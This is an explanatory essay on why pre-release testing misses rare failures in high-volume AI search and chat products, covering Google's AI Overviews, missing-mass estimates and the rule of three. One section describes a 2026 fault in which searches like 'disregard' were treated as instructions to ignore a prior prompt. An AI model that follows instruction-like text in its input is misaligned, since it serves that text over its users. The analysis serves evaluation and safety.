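# Why pre-release testing misses rare failures in products that answer billions of queries a day

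## How such products are tested before release, and what happened in May 2024

Companies that run search engines and chat assistants test each new version on a limited set of inputs before release. The released product then answers billions of queries a day, and some of its answers are bad in ways that no test revealed. A well-known case is Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and shown above the ordinary search results. Google began rolling them out to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. Reid (2024), Google's vice president for Search, wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that hundreds of millions of people were expected to have access within the week.

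Users soon began posting strange answers. In the version Gruber (2024) recorded, Google answered the query "how many rocks should i eat" by saying that geologists at UC Berkeley recommended at least one small rock per day for the minerals and vitamins. It advised people who searched for help with cheese sliding off a pizza to use glue. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* adds a suggestion to put gasoline in spaghetti. Many of the most widely shared screenshots were fakes, but Platformer reproduced the advice about rocks.

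In an explanation published at the end of the month, Google said it had tested the feature extensively through red-teaming, evaluations on samples of typical queries, and tests on a proportion of live search traffic. It admitted that some odd and inaccurate answers had still appeared, mostly for queries that people rarely make. It also said that some users were typing nonsensical new searches, apparently to provoke errors.

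### How the rocks answer came about

When a query arrives, Google's ranking systems look for relevant web pages, and a customised language model writes a summary that those pages support, with links to them. Google said that this design generally keeps AI Overviews from making things up. However, an answer can still repeat errors in the pages it draws on.

Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google the rocks question or written about it seriously, so there were hardly any pages on it. Google calls such a gap a "data void". The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, had filled this one in 2021 with a joke article about geologists. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* pointed out that the AI Overview repeated the article's headline almost word for word. According to The Journal (2024), the AI Overview cited a copy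 of the article on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company, rather than The Onion itself. The copy presumably had fewer signs around it that it was a joke, since it was on a site about geology.

The ranking systems therefore found one of the few pages on the subject, and the model summarised it faithfully, so neither step looks like a malfunction on its own.

AOL's *How Google's malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* traces the glue answer to a different source, an 11-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit, and Google acknowledged that AI Overviews had drawn on sarcastic forum posts. "Cheese not sticking to pizza" is also a much less peculiar query than a question about eating rocks. Google's remark about uncommon queries therefore fits the rocks question very well but the pizza query less well, although any one exact wording of a kitchen problem may be rare.

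### The tests

In red-teaming, people invent inputs to try to make the product fail. If the team reruns them on later versions, those inputs become part of a curated test set, which contains inputs that people chose or wrote rather than inputs drawn at random from live traffic. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes the red-teaming before launch as adversarial and partly aimed at problems specific to generative AI.

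To evaluate a product on typical queries, the company draws a sample of what users actually type, runs the product on it, and has a grader (a person or model) decide whether each answer is a failure. For ordinary search results, Google uses more than 10,000 external human raters, who follow guidelines more than 160 pages long. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes a typical task in which raters receive a sample of "a few hundred" queries and compare the current results for each with the results after a proposed change.

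In a live traffic experiment, the company switches the feature on for a small share of real users and compares them with a control group. The share usually starts at 0.1% of people, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. Analysts then look at what people click on, how many searches they make, how often they abandon a search and how long they take to click. Google began testing AI Overviews on a subset of ordinary users in March 2024, Search Engine Land reported, after an opt-in trial of about ten months in Search Labs, its programme for experimental features.

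In 2023 Google ran 719,326 search quality tests with raters, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons and 16,871 live traffic experiments, and it launched 4,781 changes to Search. These tests are mainly meant to find out whether a change improves results overall. *Search evaluation at Google* (Huffman, 2008), written when Huffman led that work, explains the reasoning with an invented proposal to move any page whose title begins with T up three places. The change would improve a few searches, which its proposer could cite as examples, but a representative sample would show that it makes search worse overall.

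This kind of testing is a problem for AI Overviews because a change that improves most searches will pass even if it gives very bad answers to a few queries that the sample does not include. Huffman acknowledged that nearly every ranking change makes some searches worse, and that Google can only ever measure a small fraction of the queries it will receive.

### Failures and failure rates

A few terms are needed to say exactly what such tests measure. The *query distribution* is the probability that the next input to the product is any given query. A *failure* is an answer that breaks a stated standard, such as being false, harmful or against the product's policy. The *failure rate* is the share of answers, under a stated query distribution, that are failures. If $P(q)$ is the probability that the next query is $q$, and $f(q)$ is the chance that the product's answer to $q$ is a failure, then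 the failure rate is

$$p = \sum_q P(q)\,f(q).$$

Whether an answer counts as a failure depends partly on the standard used to judge it. The rocks answer failed by the standard of truth but passed by the standard of agreement with the linked page. Google's explanation gives only one number on failures, a rate below one in 7 million unique queries. That rate covers only violations of its content policy, meaning answers that are potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so it leaves out answers that are wrong but break no rule.

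The query distribution affects the failure rate just as much. Suppose a product gets only one question wrong in a curated test set of 1,000, the one about eating rocks. Its failure rate on the test is 0.1%. If people ask that question once in every billion live searches, the same fault adds one billionth to the live failure rate. If a screenshot goes viral and the question becomes a thousand times more common, the fault adds one millionth, even though the product has not changed.

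Long before AI Overviews, Google's evaluators saw how weighting queries can change a test's result. Huffman describes a proposal to make the search engine treat more words as synonyms. It looked quite good on an unweighted sample of the affected queries. When the team gave more weight to queries where the change would affect users more, they found that it went much too far and had made "small" and "big" synonyms in Chinese.

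Failures rarely occur in isolation. A *failure class* is a group of queries that fail for the same reason. When asked what colour highlighters the CIA uses, the AI Overview answered "black", which was an Onion joke from 2005. That query shares no substantive words with the question about rocks, but both failed because the system took satire for fact. Each query in a class can be extremely rare even when the class as a whole is fairly common.

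Google reported more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire, humor and potentially misleading user-generated content. For some kinds of query, it stopped showing AI Overviews altogether. Withholding answers becomes harder as products are expected to answer more queries. From its first trial in 2025, AI Mode, a form of Google Search that takes follow-up questions, was meant to answer far more queries than AI Overviews did.

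### The volume of live traffic

Google's most recent published total, from 2025, is more than 5 trillion searches a year (Search Engine Land, *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*). That is about 13.7 billion searches a day, or nearly 160,000 a second. AI Overviews appear on only some of them.

The true number is now higher than 13.7 billion a day. On the same day that Google released its figure, the researcher Rand Fishkin published an outside estimate that already put the yearly total at 5.9 trillion. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The company gave neither a percentage nor a new total (Abu-Fadel, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*, 2026).

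The figures for AI Mode cover users and growth, but not the number of queries. Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*, reported over a billion monthly users in May 2026 and said queries had more than doubled every quarter since the launch a year earlier, which compounds to at least an eightfold rise. The average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience by July.

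ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists that as the latest official daily figure, but it is almost certainly out of date. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, CTV News reported, and by the end of September ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion, according to the Serbian site Naslovi.net's *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

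Even a large test is tiny compared with these volumes. The table shows how long each product takes to receive as many inputs as a test contains, at the daily totals above.

| Inputs in the test | Google Search (13.7 billion a day) | ChatGPT (2.5 billion a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (one rater task) | 2 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 63 milliseconds | 0.35 seconds |
| 1 million | 6.3 seconds | 35 seconds |

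Even a full year of tests covers only a small share of the queries Google Search receives. Google ran 719,326 search quality tests in 2023. If each had used 300 fresh queries, a generous assumption, the tests would have covered about 216 million queries, which Google Search now receives in roughly 23 minutes.

### Three ways to miss a failure

A test can miss a failure because it is too small or for other reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

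Testers sometimes missed a failure because they never tried the input that caused it. A red team can try only what its members think of, and before May 2024 a question about eating rocks was one of countless absurd ones somebody might type. More questions of the kinds already in the test set would not have helped, but a tester who had thought of satire as a possible source of failures could have turned Onion headlines into queries and would probably have found the fault in an afternoon. After the launch, the writer Parker Molloy ran her own tests and found that the system could not tell satire from news.

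A random sample of live traffic can include queries that testers would not have thought of, but it may be too small to catch rare failures. If one answer in 100,000 is a failure, about 99 in 100 samples of 1,000 answers will contain no failures. A larger sample is more likely to include one, but the rarer the failure, the more answers testers have to check.

A failure can also occur during a test without anyone recognising it. A live experiment on 0.1% of Google's traffic covers some 13.7 million searches a day, far more than any group of raters could read, so analysts rely on clicks and abandoned searches. In those data, someone who reads that geologists recommend eating a rock a day, finds it absurd and closes the page may look much like someone whose question Google has answered. A rater who checked the answer only against the page it linked to would also have passed it. People had used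 AI Overviews billions of times in Search Labs before the launch, and it would be surprising if no such answer had appeared. Google's explanation doesn't mention any earlier sighting of the rock or glue answers.

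## Why no test set covers the rare queries

A sample of live traffic contains the most common queries many times over but misses most of the rare ones. This matters because rare queries together make up a large share of the traffic in search logs. A company could test each of the few million most common queries and still leave much of what people type untested.

### Zipf's law and the long tail

Suppose an analyst ranks all the queries a search engine receives, from the most common to the least. Under *Zipf's law*, the probability that the next query is the one with rank $i$ is

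$$P(i) = \frac{i^{-s}}{\sum_j j^{-s}}.$$

The linguist George Zipf made this pattern famous by counting words in texts. The exponent $s$ sets how quickly popularity falls. At $s = 1$, the tenth most popular query is a tenth as common as the first, and the millionth is a millionth as common.

The *long tail* of search consists of the queries far down the ranking, which are each a tiny share of traffic but so numerous that together they make up a large share. With $s = 1.1$ and an endless list of queries, the million most common make up about 76% of traffic, and the billion most common make up only 88%. If each query were instead half as common as the one above it, the top 20 would make up all but a millionth of the traffic. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, as in Zipf's law, its rare outcomes keep a substantial share of the total even very far down the ranking.

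One way to check for the law is to count repeats in a log. If the law holds, the number of distinct queries that occur exactly $x$ times is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 1 + 1/s$. *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019) compared 16 families of distribution on two commercial logs, one of about 2.5 million queries from the search engine Excite and one of 14 million from Microsoft's MSN. A power law of this kind was the best discrete model for both. This result is informative because power laws fitted the lengths of documents and queries badly, and other models fitted most of the word counts better.

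The fit was good for rare queries but poor for those that occurred more than about 100 times in the Excite log or about 10 times in the MSN log. This matters little here, because a test will include the frequent queries anyway. The age of the logs is a bigger weakness, because the average query in them was only two or three words long, and longer queries can vary in many more ways.

Chat prompts are often much longer, and exact repeats seem to be less common. The best-known public collection is WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that only 5.81% of 13,197 sampled WildChat prompts were exact duplicates. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) started from 3.2 million WildChat conversations and had 2.3 million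 different prompts left after removing duplicates and empty strings.

These counts are only a rough guide to what people ask ChatGPT. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge bursts of prompts in the later WildChat data that used identical templates for tasks such as translation and seemed to come from automated use. *How2Everything* (2026) found that WildChat's mix of query types differs systematically from the mix OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. Repetition also varies from site to site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of duplicate prompts within each month, and substantial overlap between months, on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from competing models.

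### The 15% of searches that are new

In 2007 Udi Manber, then a vice president of engineering at Google, said that Google had never seen 20–25% of each day's queries before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007). Google soon called this a ballpark figure and pointed out that it did not keep searches going back to 1998. Schwartz's *That 25% New Queries Figure?* also quotes Matt Cutts of Google, who thought the estimate was about right for one day's queries compared with those of the previous month or so.

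The figure fell to 15% in 2013, and Google has repeated it several times since, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) recounts. At 13.7 billion searches a day, 15% is about 2 billion new queries every day, or 24,000 a second. The figure may have fallen from 20–25% because Google compared each day with a longer record, not because people's searches became more repetitive. Google has not said how far back the record behind the 15% goes.

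John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, returned to the share of unseen queries at an event in New York in 2025. According to the reporter's notes in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*, he had expected language models to raise it, but it was still around 15% each time it was recalculated. He attributed this to people continuing to look for new things as life changes.

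The remark probably predates AI Mode's US launch in May 2025. AI Mode's longer queries have multiplied since then, so the share of new wordings could well be higher now. Google has not published a newer figure.

### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Google's 15% is the share of queries that are still new after an enormous number of searches. A test team has a far smaller sample, and the equivalent figure for it is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next live query is of a kind absent from that sample. A kind can be a single exact wording, a group of paraphrases or any other grouping, as long as each query belongs to exactly one.

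It may seem impossible to measure this without knowing what the sample lacks. However, there is a simple estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If $n$ is the number of queries in the sample and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that occur in it exactly once, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To see why it works, imagine setting aside one query from the sample and asking whether its kind appears among the other $n-1$. It will be missing exactly when that kind occurred only once in the full sample. The share of such singletons is therefore the share of queries that would have been new to the rest of the sample. In fact, on average it exactly equals the missing mass of a sample one query smaller:

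$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i P(i)\,\bigl(1-P(i)\bigr)^{n-1}.$$

Suppose a company draws 10,000 queries at random from live traffic, and 7,000 of them occur just once in the sample. The estimated share of live traffic made up of queries not in the sample is then 7,000/10,000, or 70%. With a sample this large, the estimate will usually be within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. At Google's volume, 70% would be 9.6 billion searches a day.

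By a similar calculation, if 5.81% of the prompts in Schelpe's WildChat sample repeated an earlier one, at most twice that share had a duplicate in the sample, and at least 88% occurred only once. After more than 13,000 prompts, the chance that the next one would be new, word for word, was still around nine in ten.

The estimate works only for random samples. In a curated test set of 10,000 different prompts, every prompt would be a singleton, but only because the writers avoided repeats, so the singleton count can't be used to estimate anything about live traffic. Estimating the number of unseen kinds, or how many new ones a larger sample would contain, requires other methods.

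A large missing mass also doesn't prevent a sample from measuring an average. If 50 of the 10,000 sampled answers are failures, 0.5% is a fair estimate of the failure rate on all traffic, including the 70% that the sample lacks. The singletons were drawn at random from the long tail, so they represent the rest of it. The company therefore knows roughly how many bad answers to expect, but it can identify and fix only the ones in its sample.

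### How slowly a larger sample helps

The obvious remedy is to test more queries, and Zipf's law gives the rate at which this pays off. A sample of $n$ queries will contain most queries whose probability is well above $1/n$. Since the probability at rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-s}$, the sample reaches down to a rank of about $n^{1/s}$. The total probability of everything below rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-(s-1)}$. Putting $n^{1/s}$ in place of $r$ gives, for $s$ above 1,

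$$M_n \propto n^{-(1-1/s)}.$$

At $s = 1.1$ the exponent is about −0.09. A sample ten times as large reaches about eight times as far down the ranking but cuts the missing mass by only 19%. Halving the missing mass requires a sample $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as large. In the example above, the company would need about 20 million queries to reduce the missing mass from 70% to 35%.

These numbers depend heavily on the exponent, as the table shows. The last column starts from the example's 70% and assumes the sample is already large enough for the formula to hold.

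| $s$ | Cut in missing mass from a tenfold sample | Sample needed to halve it | Missing mass at 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19% | 2,048 times as large | 46% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 64 times as large | 32% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 8 times as large | 15% |
| 2.0 | 68% | 4 times as large | 7% |

The value 1.1 is an illustration, and some evidence suggests higher ones. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025), citing earlier work, gives about 1.2 for code and documentation questions put to language models. AOL search data suggest a still higher value. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Comparing AOL's Search Data to Google's Estimate of Unique Queries* (2007), a forum member called JohnMu found that 59% of queries in three months of data occurred once, 17% twice and 8% three times. These are probably shares of the distinct queries rather than of all searches. In a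 large sample from a Zipf distribution, the share of distinct queries that occur only once approaches $1/s$, so 59% would mean an $s$ of about 1.7. By the same numbers, the missing mass is at most a third. But JohnMu warned that some of the pairs may have been one person clicking through to the second page of results, which would make queries look more repetitive than they were and raise the estimate of $s$.

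Google's figure is hard to reconcile with an exponent that high. Its traffic grew from more than 2 trillion searches a year in 2016 to more than 5 trillion, according to Search Engine Land. If Google always compares a day's queries with those from a period of the same length, that period now contains about two and a half times as many queries. At $s = 1.7$, this growth would have cut the share of new queries from 15% to about 10%, a drop Google would surely have noticed. At $s = 1.1$, the share would have fallen only to about 14%.

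The figure could also have stayed up for the reason Mueller gave, which is that news events, new products and new names create queries that nobody had a reason to type before. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed query distribution. To the extent that this explains the 15% figure, even a complete record of last year's searches would miss some of tomorrow's queries.

### Whether a new query is a new kind of query

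Counting unseen strings may greatly exaggerate how much of the traffic a test leaves uncovered, because most new strings are new ways of asking old questions. Someone who types "why won't the cheese stay on my pizza slice" may well be the first person to use those exact words, but a system that can answer the usual version can probably answer this one. Language models are useful because they generalise in this way.

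In terms of failure rates, let $M$ be the missing mass, $p_{\text{seen}}$ the failure rate on live queries of kinds that the sample contains, and $p_{\text{unseen}}$ the failure rate on the rest. The overall failure rate is

$$p = (1-M)\,p_{\text{seen}} + M\,p_{\text{unseen}}.$$

If the model generalises perfectly, the two rates are equal and the size of $M$ doesn't matter. The sceptic claims that the rates are nearly equal, or that $M$ becomes small once paraphrases count as one kind.

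Grouping paraphrases reduces the missing mass but doesn't eliminate it. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) studied 120,000 queries, grouped by meaning, from ORCAS, a public search log. Of these queries, 30% were alone in their group, so by the Good–Turing estimate about 30% of further queries would match nothing in the sample, even allowing for rewording. In Schelpe's WildChat sample, the share of duplicates rises from 5.81% to 31.32% when near-duplicates are included. By that count, between 37% and 69% of prompts had no near-duplicate in the sample, while about 90% had no exact duplicate.

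Similar wording is also an unreliable sign that two queries need the same answer. Cui and colleagues studied semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new query closely resembles an old one. Of the systems they tested, only theirs always kept wrong answers within the set limit. With that limit at 1% of all queries, it could reuse an answer for only about 7% of the search queries. The rate was low partly because the system had to learn which matches were safe. A cache with perfect hindsight could have reused answers at least twice as often, but most search queries in the study still had no stored answer that the cache could safely reuse.

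This is weaker evidence against the sceptic than it may seem, because a cache returns old text unchanged, while a language model writes a new answer and can account for the difference between two similar questions. The 7% shows that similarity between questions is a poor guide to whether they have the same answer, but not that models fail when the wording changes.

Testers need to cover classes of failure, rather than every distinct query string or every set of paraphrases. A single class can include queries with different meanings, and it can include one wording of a question but not another.

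### The "disregard" fault

In May 2026, two years after AI Overviews launched, people who searched Google for the word "disregard", expecting a dictionary definition, got an AI Overview that treated the word as an instruction. The answer quoted in Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) was "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Searches for "ignore", "forget", "remember", "start" and "finished" also went wrong, and adding the word "definition" did not help. Most other words still produced definitions.

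The fault was also erratic. Engadget staff reproduced it on their own accounts, but in a private browser window Google gave the correct definition the first time and the wrong kind of answer the second (*Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore*, 2026). Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026) also found differences between devices.

Google said that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix. It told MacRumors that the problem was unrelated to the redesign of Search it had announced that same week, according to *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google*. Reid explained the cause in a podcast interview in June (PPC Land, 2026). Google had been adding definitions for many more words in many more languages, and the system also treated some of those words as instructions. Google had fixed the bug by the time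 of the interview.

People had looked up the ordinary English words "disregard" and "ignore" on Google for years, so any large sample of past traffic could have contained them, and the answers would have been fine. The missing mass depends only on which queries people type and which ones are in the sample, so it stays the same when a company changes its product, even if the change breaks queries that used to work. A test result for a query therefore holds only for the version of the product that was tested.

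The fault was new if we count classes of failure, and in one respect it supports the sceptic. The affected words had little in common as vocabulary, but most of them failed for the same reason, so testers would not have needed to try them all. Anyone who ran "ignore" through the new feature a few times would probably have found the problem. Once testers suspected it, they could have run every verb in the dictionary through the system and used a simple program to check whether each answer contained a definition. Google hasn't said whether anyone tried this before release.

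### Why failure classes are hard to list in advance

The difficult part is suspecting the problem. A list of topics would not have helped, because "disregard" and "disparage" would both appear under vocabulary, and their dictionary meanings don't suggest that only one of them will fail. The difference comes from how a language model handles its input. The model receives both the user's words and its instructions as text, and has to distinguish between them. A bare imperative verb can therefore be ambiguous to the model, though it never was to an ordinary dictionary lookup. This class of queries did not exist until Google used a language model to handle them.

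Engineers already knew that language models can mistake text for instructions. But there are more ways to test for that weakness than any team can try, so testing single dictionary words seems obvious only in hindsight. The satire failures of 2024 were hard to foresee in the same way.

Even after a class of failures is discovered, its limits can be unclear. Futurism reported that the search "love me" got the reply "I love you!", which fits the idea that the system was treating searches as conversation. But it also reported that a search for "deferent", which is an adjective and not a command, produced a remark about people confusing the word with "different" and no definition. That failure may have had a related cause, or it may have been a separate fault that people noticed only because they were already looking. A team that tested only command words after the fix might have missed it.

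Companies can partly make up for this by testing most heavily the queries where a failure would do the most harm. Reid said that Google applies extra scrutiny before launch to what it calls "your money or your life" queries, such as medical and financial ones. That is a sensible use of limited testing, since some failures, such as the broken definition of "ignore", do little damage. But Google selects those queries by topic, and the same flaw can cause failures across topics. A model that presents satire as fact in an answer about highlighters can also do so in an answer about mushrooms.

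A company can also estimate how incomplete its list of classes is by applying Good–Turing to the failures themselves. Suppose graders find 20 failures in a random sample of live traffic and sort them by cause, and 14 have a cause that no other failure in the sample shares. Then about 14/20, or 70%, of future failures will have causes that are not on the list. With only 20 failures, the estimate could be off by 30 points either way. It also depends on how finely the graders divide the causes, which is partly a matter of judgement, as the case of "deferent" shows. If one answer in 100,000 is a failure, graders would have to check about 2 million answers to find even 20 failures.

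## What a test with no failures rules out

Most tests check far fewer answers than these products give in a day, so a product that fails many thousands of times a day can pass a test without any failures. If the test queries came at random from live traffic, a clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't mean the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company draws $n$ queries at random and graders find no failure among the answers. If the failure rate is $p$, each answer is acceptable with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ are acceptable is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

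$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the 95% upper limit is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) introduced it to many doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications. The second paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

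The table applies the rule to a product that answers 13.7 billion queries a day, the volume of Google Search.

| Queries tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 41 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 4.1 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 41,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 410 |

The last column gives an upper limit on daily failures, not the expected number. A product that passes a test of 10,000 queries might fail 4 million times a day or hardly ever, and the test can't show which.

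A test's *detection limit* is the failure rate below which it is more likely than not to find no failures. For a test of $n$ queries, the limit is about $0.7/n$. For 10,000 queries that is 0.007%, so a product with 900,000 failures a day would pass more often than not.

The 95% means that a product with a failure rate above $3/n$ would show at least one failure in 95% or more of such tests. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below $3/n$. The distinction matters if a team keeps testing new versions until one passes. If 14 versions all have a failure rate of exactly $3/n$, the chance that at least one of them has no failures in its test is slightly better than even.

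The rule also shows how many answers must be checked to support a very low failure rate. Google's explanation of May 2024 put policy violations below one in 7 million unique queries. To support a limit that low, graders would need to find no violations in about 21 million randomly drawn queries. If they found one, the limit would rise to about $4.7/n$, and they would need 33 million queries to support the same rate. At a minute per answer, checking 21 million answers would take 350,000 hours, or 35 hours for each of Google's 10,000 raters. That is feasible, but repeating it for every new version would be a lot of work.

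Google did not say how many answers it had checked. Its figure also counts each unique query once, whether one person typed it or a million people did. It therefore doesn't measure the failure rate across live traffic, which is the rate that the rule of three limits.

### What the rule assumes

The rule of three assumes that the queries are random, independent draws from live traffic, that the product stays the same, and that the grader recognises every failure. The last assumption is rarely true, and if the grader misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

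Independence fails when testers sample related queries together. Suppose 10,000 queries come from 1,000 conversations of ten queries each, and a conversation that goes wrong usually goes wrong throughout. The team then has little more information than 1,000 separate queries would give, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 0.3% than to 0.03%. Engineers who test self-driving cars have the same problem, because a car's software makes many decisions in a row about the same situation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence approximate at best in that setting. A company can mostly avoid the problem by sampling single queries from all of its traffic.

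Keeping the product the same is harder, since the web pages behind an AI Overview can change at any time. The queries change too, so an upper limit on the failure rate based on last month's traffic may not hold for this month's.

### Why a curated test set can't limit the failure rate

When testers choose the queries, a test with no failures limits the failure rate only for the kinds of queries they chose. Suppose one live query in 10,000 is of a kind that the product fails on and the testers never thought of. The product could pass a million hand-picked prompts and still fail 1.37 million times a day at Google's volume of 13.7 billion daily queries.

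A natural objection is that curated sets, especially those from red-teaming, are much harder than ordinary traffic, so a product that passes them should do even better in normal use. There is a condition under which this works. Let $P(q)$ be the probability of query $q$ in live traffic and $Q(q)$ its probability in the test. If $Q(q) \ge c\,P(q)$ for every query, then

$$p_{\text{live}} \le \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{c}.$$

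The test may contain as many extra hard queries as the team likes, as long as it doesn't omit or badly underrepresent anything that users type. A set written by hand omits almost everything, which makes $c$ zero. If a team draws half of its test at random from live traffic, $c$ is at least one half, and a test with no failures gives a limit of $6/n$. The random half alone would give the same limit, so the curated half doesn't lower it.

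The objection is persuasive partly because its reasoning works for bridges. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will also hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this reasoning depends on a known source of stress and on behaviour that changes smoothly as the stress increases. Software usually has neither, so they regard stress testing as a way to find bugs, not to measure reliability. The same is true of language models, since a model might resist an elaborate attempt to override its instructions and still mishandle the single word "disregard".

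Curated tests are much better than random ones at showing that a fault exists. If one in a billion live queries triggers a certain fault, a random sample needs about 700 million queries for an even chance of including one that does. A tester who suspects the fault can type such a query in a few seconds, and a single bad answer is enough to show that the fault exists.

### How long a clean run is likely to last

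A company about to release a product may also want to know how long it can expect to go without a failure. To calculate this, it needs a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test result. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $n$ clean queries, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is then

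$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

This probability equals one half when $m = n+1$, so after a test with no failures, there is a 50% chance that another test of about the same length will also have none. Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of at least 1,000 more failure-free hours.

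At Google's volume, 21 million queries arrive in a little over two minutes. A test of that size with no failures therefore gives only a 50% chance that the next two minutes of full traffic will also have none. Raising that chance to 95% takes a failure-free test with 19 times as many queries as the period it is meant to cover. For one day of traffic, that is about 260 billion queries.

These results depend on the prior, and the uniform prior is a strange description of anyone's beliefs. It implies an average failure rate of 50% and only a one-in-a-million chance that the rate is below one in a million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, gives more weight to rates very close to 0 or 1. With that prior, the 95% limit after a clean test is about $1.9/n$ instead of $3/n$, and the chance of a second clean run of equal length is 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors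 in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to put real knowledge into the prior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

What assessors already know about a system can greatly change how much failure-free testing they need. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. At the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the uniform prior and the rule of three both give 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who was 10% sure would need 476 million.

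Their method makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything the assessor has not specified. An assessor who applied the same formula to the rate of one in 7 million would need 5.3 million clean queries, instead of 21 million, if they began 90% sure that the true rate was a hundred times lower than that. If they began only 10% sure, they would need 36 million.

The number of failure-free tests required can depend on details of the prior that nobody would think to defend. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered software that must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. Under the uniform prior, the software must first complete 4,602 tasks without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in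 a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst assumptions about how the probability was spread within each range, the requirement rose to 46,861 tasks.

### The argument that testing is not enough

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of a system that just met this standard would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

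Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for aircraft, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and fixing a program improves its reliability more and more slowly, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it prevents fewer failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

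A fix can fail or introduce a new fault. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing than to start counting clean queries again from zero. In their example with the uniform prior, one failure raises the total number of tasks required from 4,602 to 9,229.

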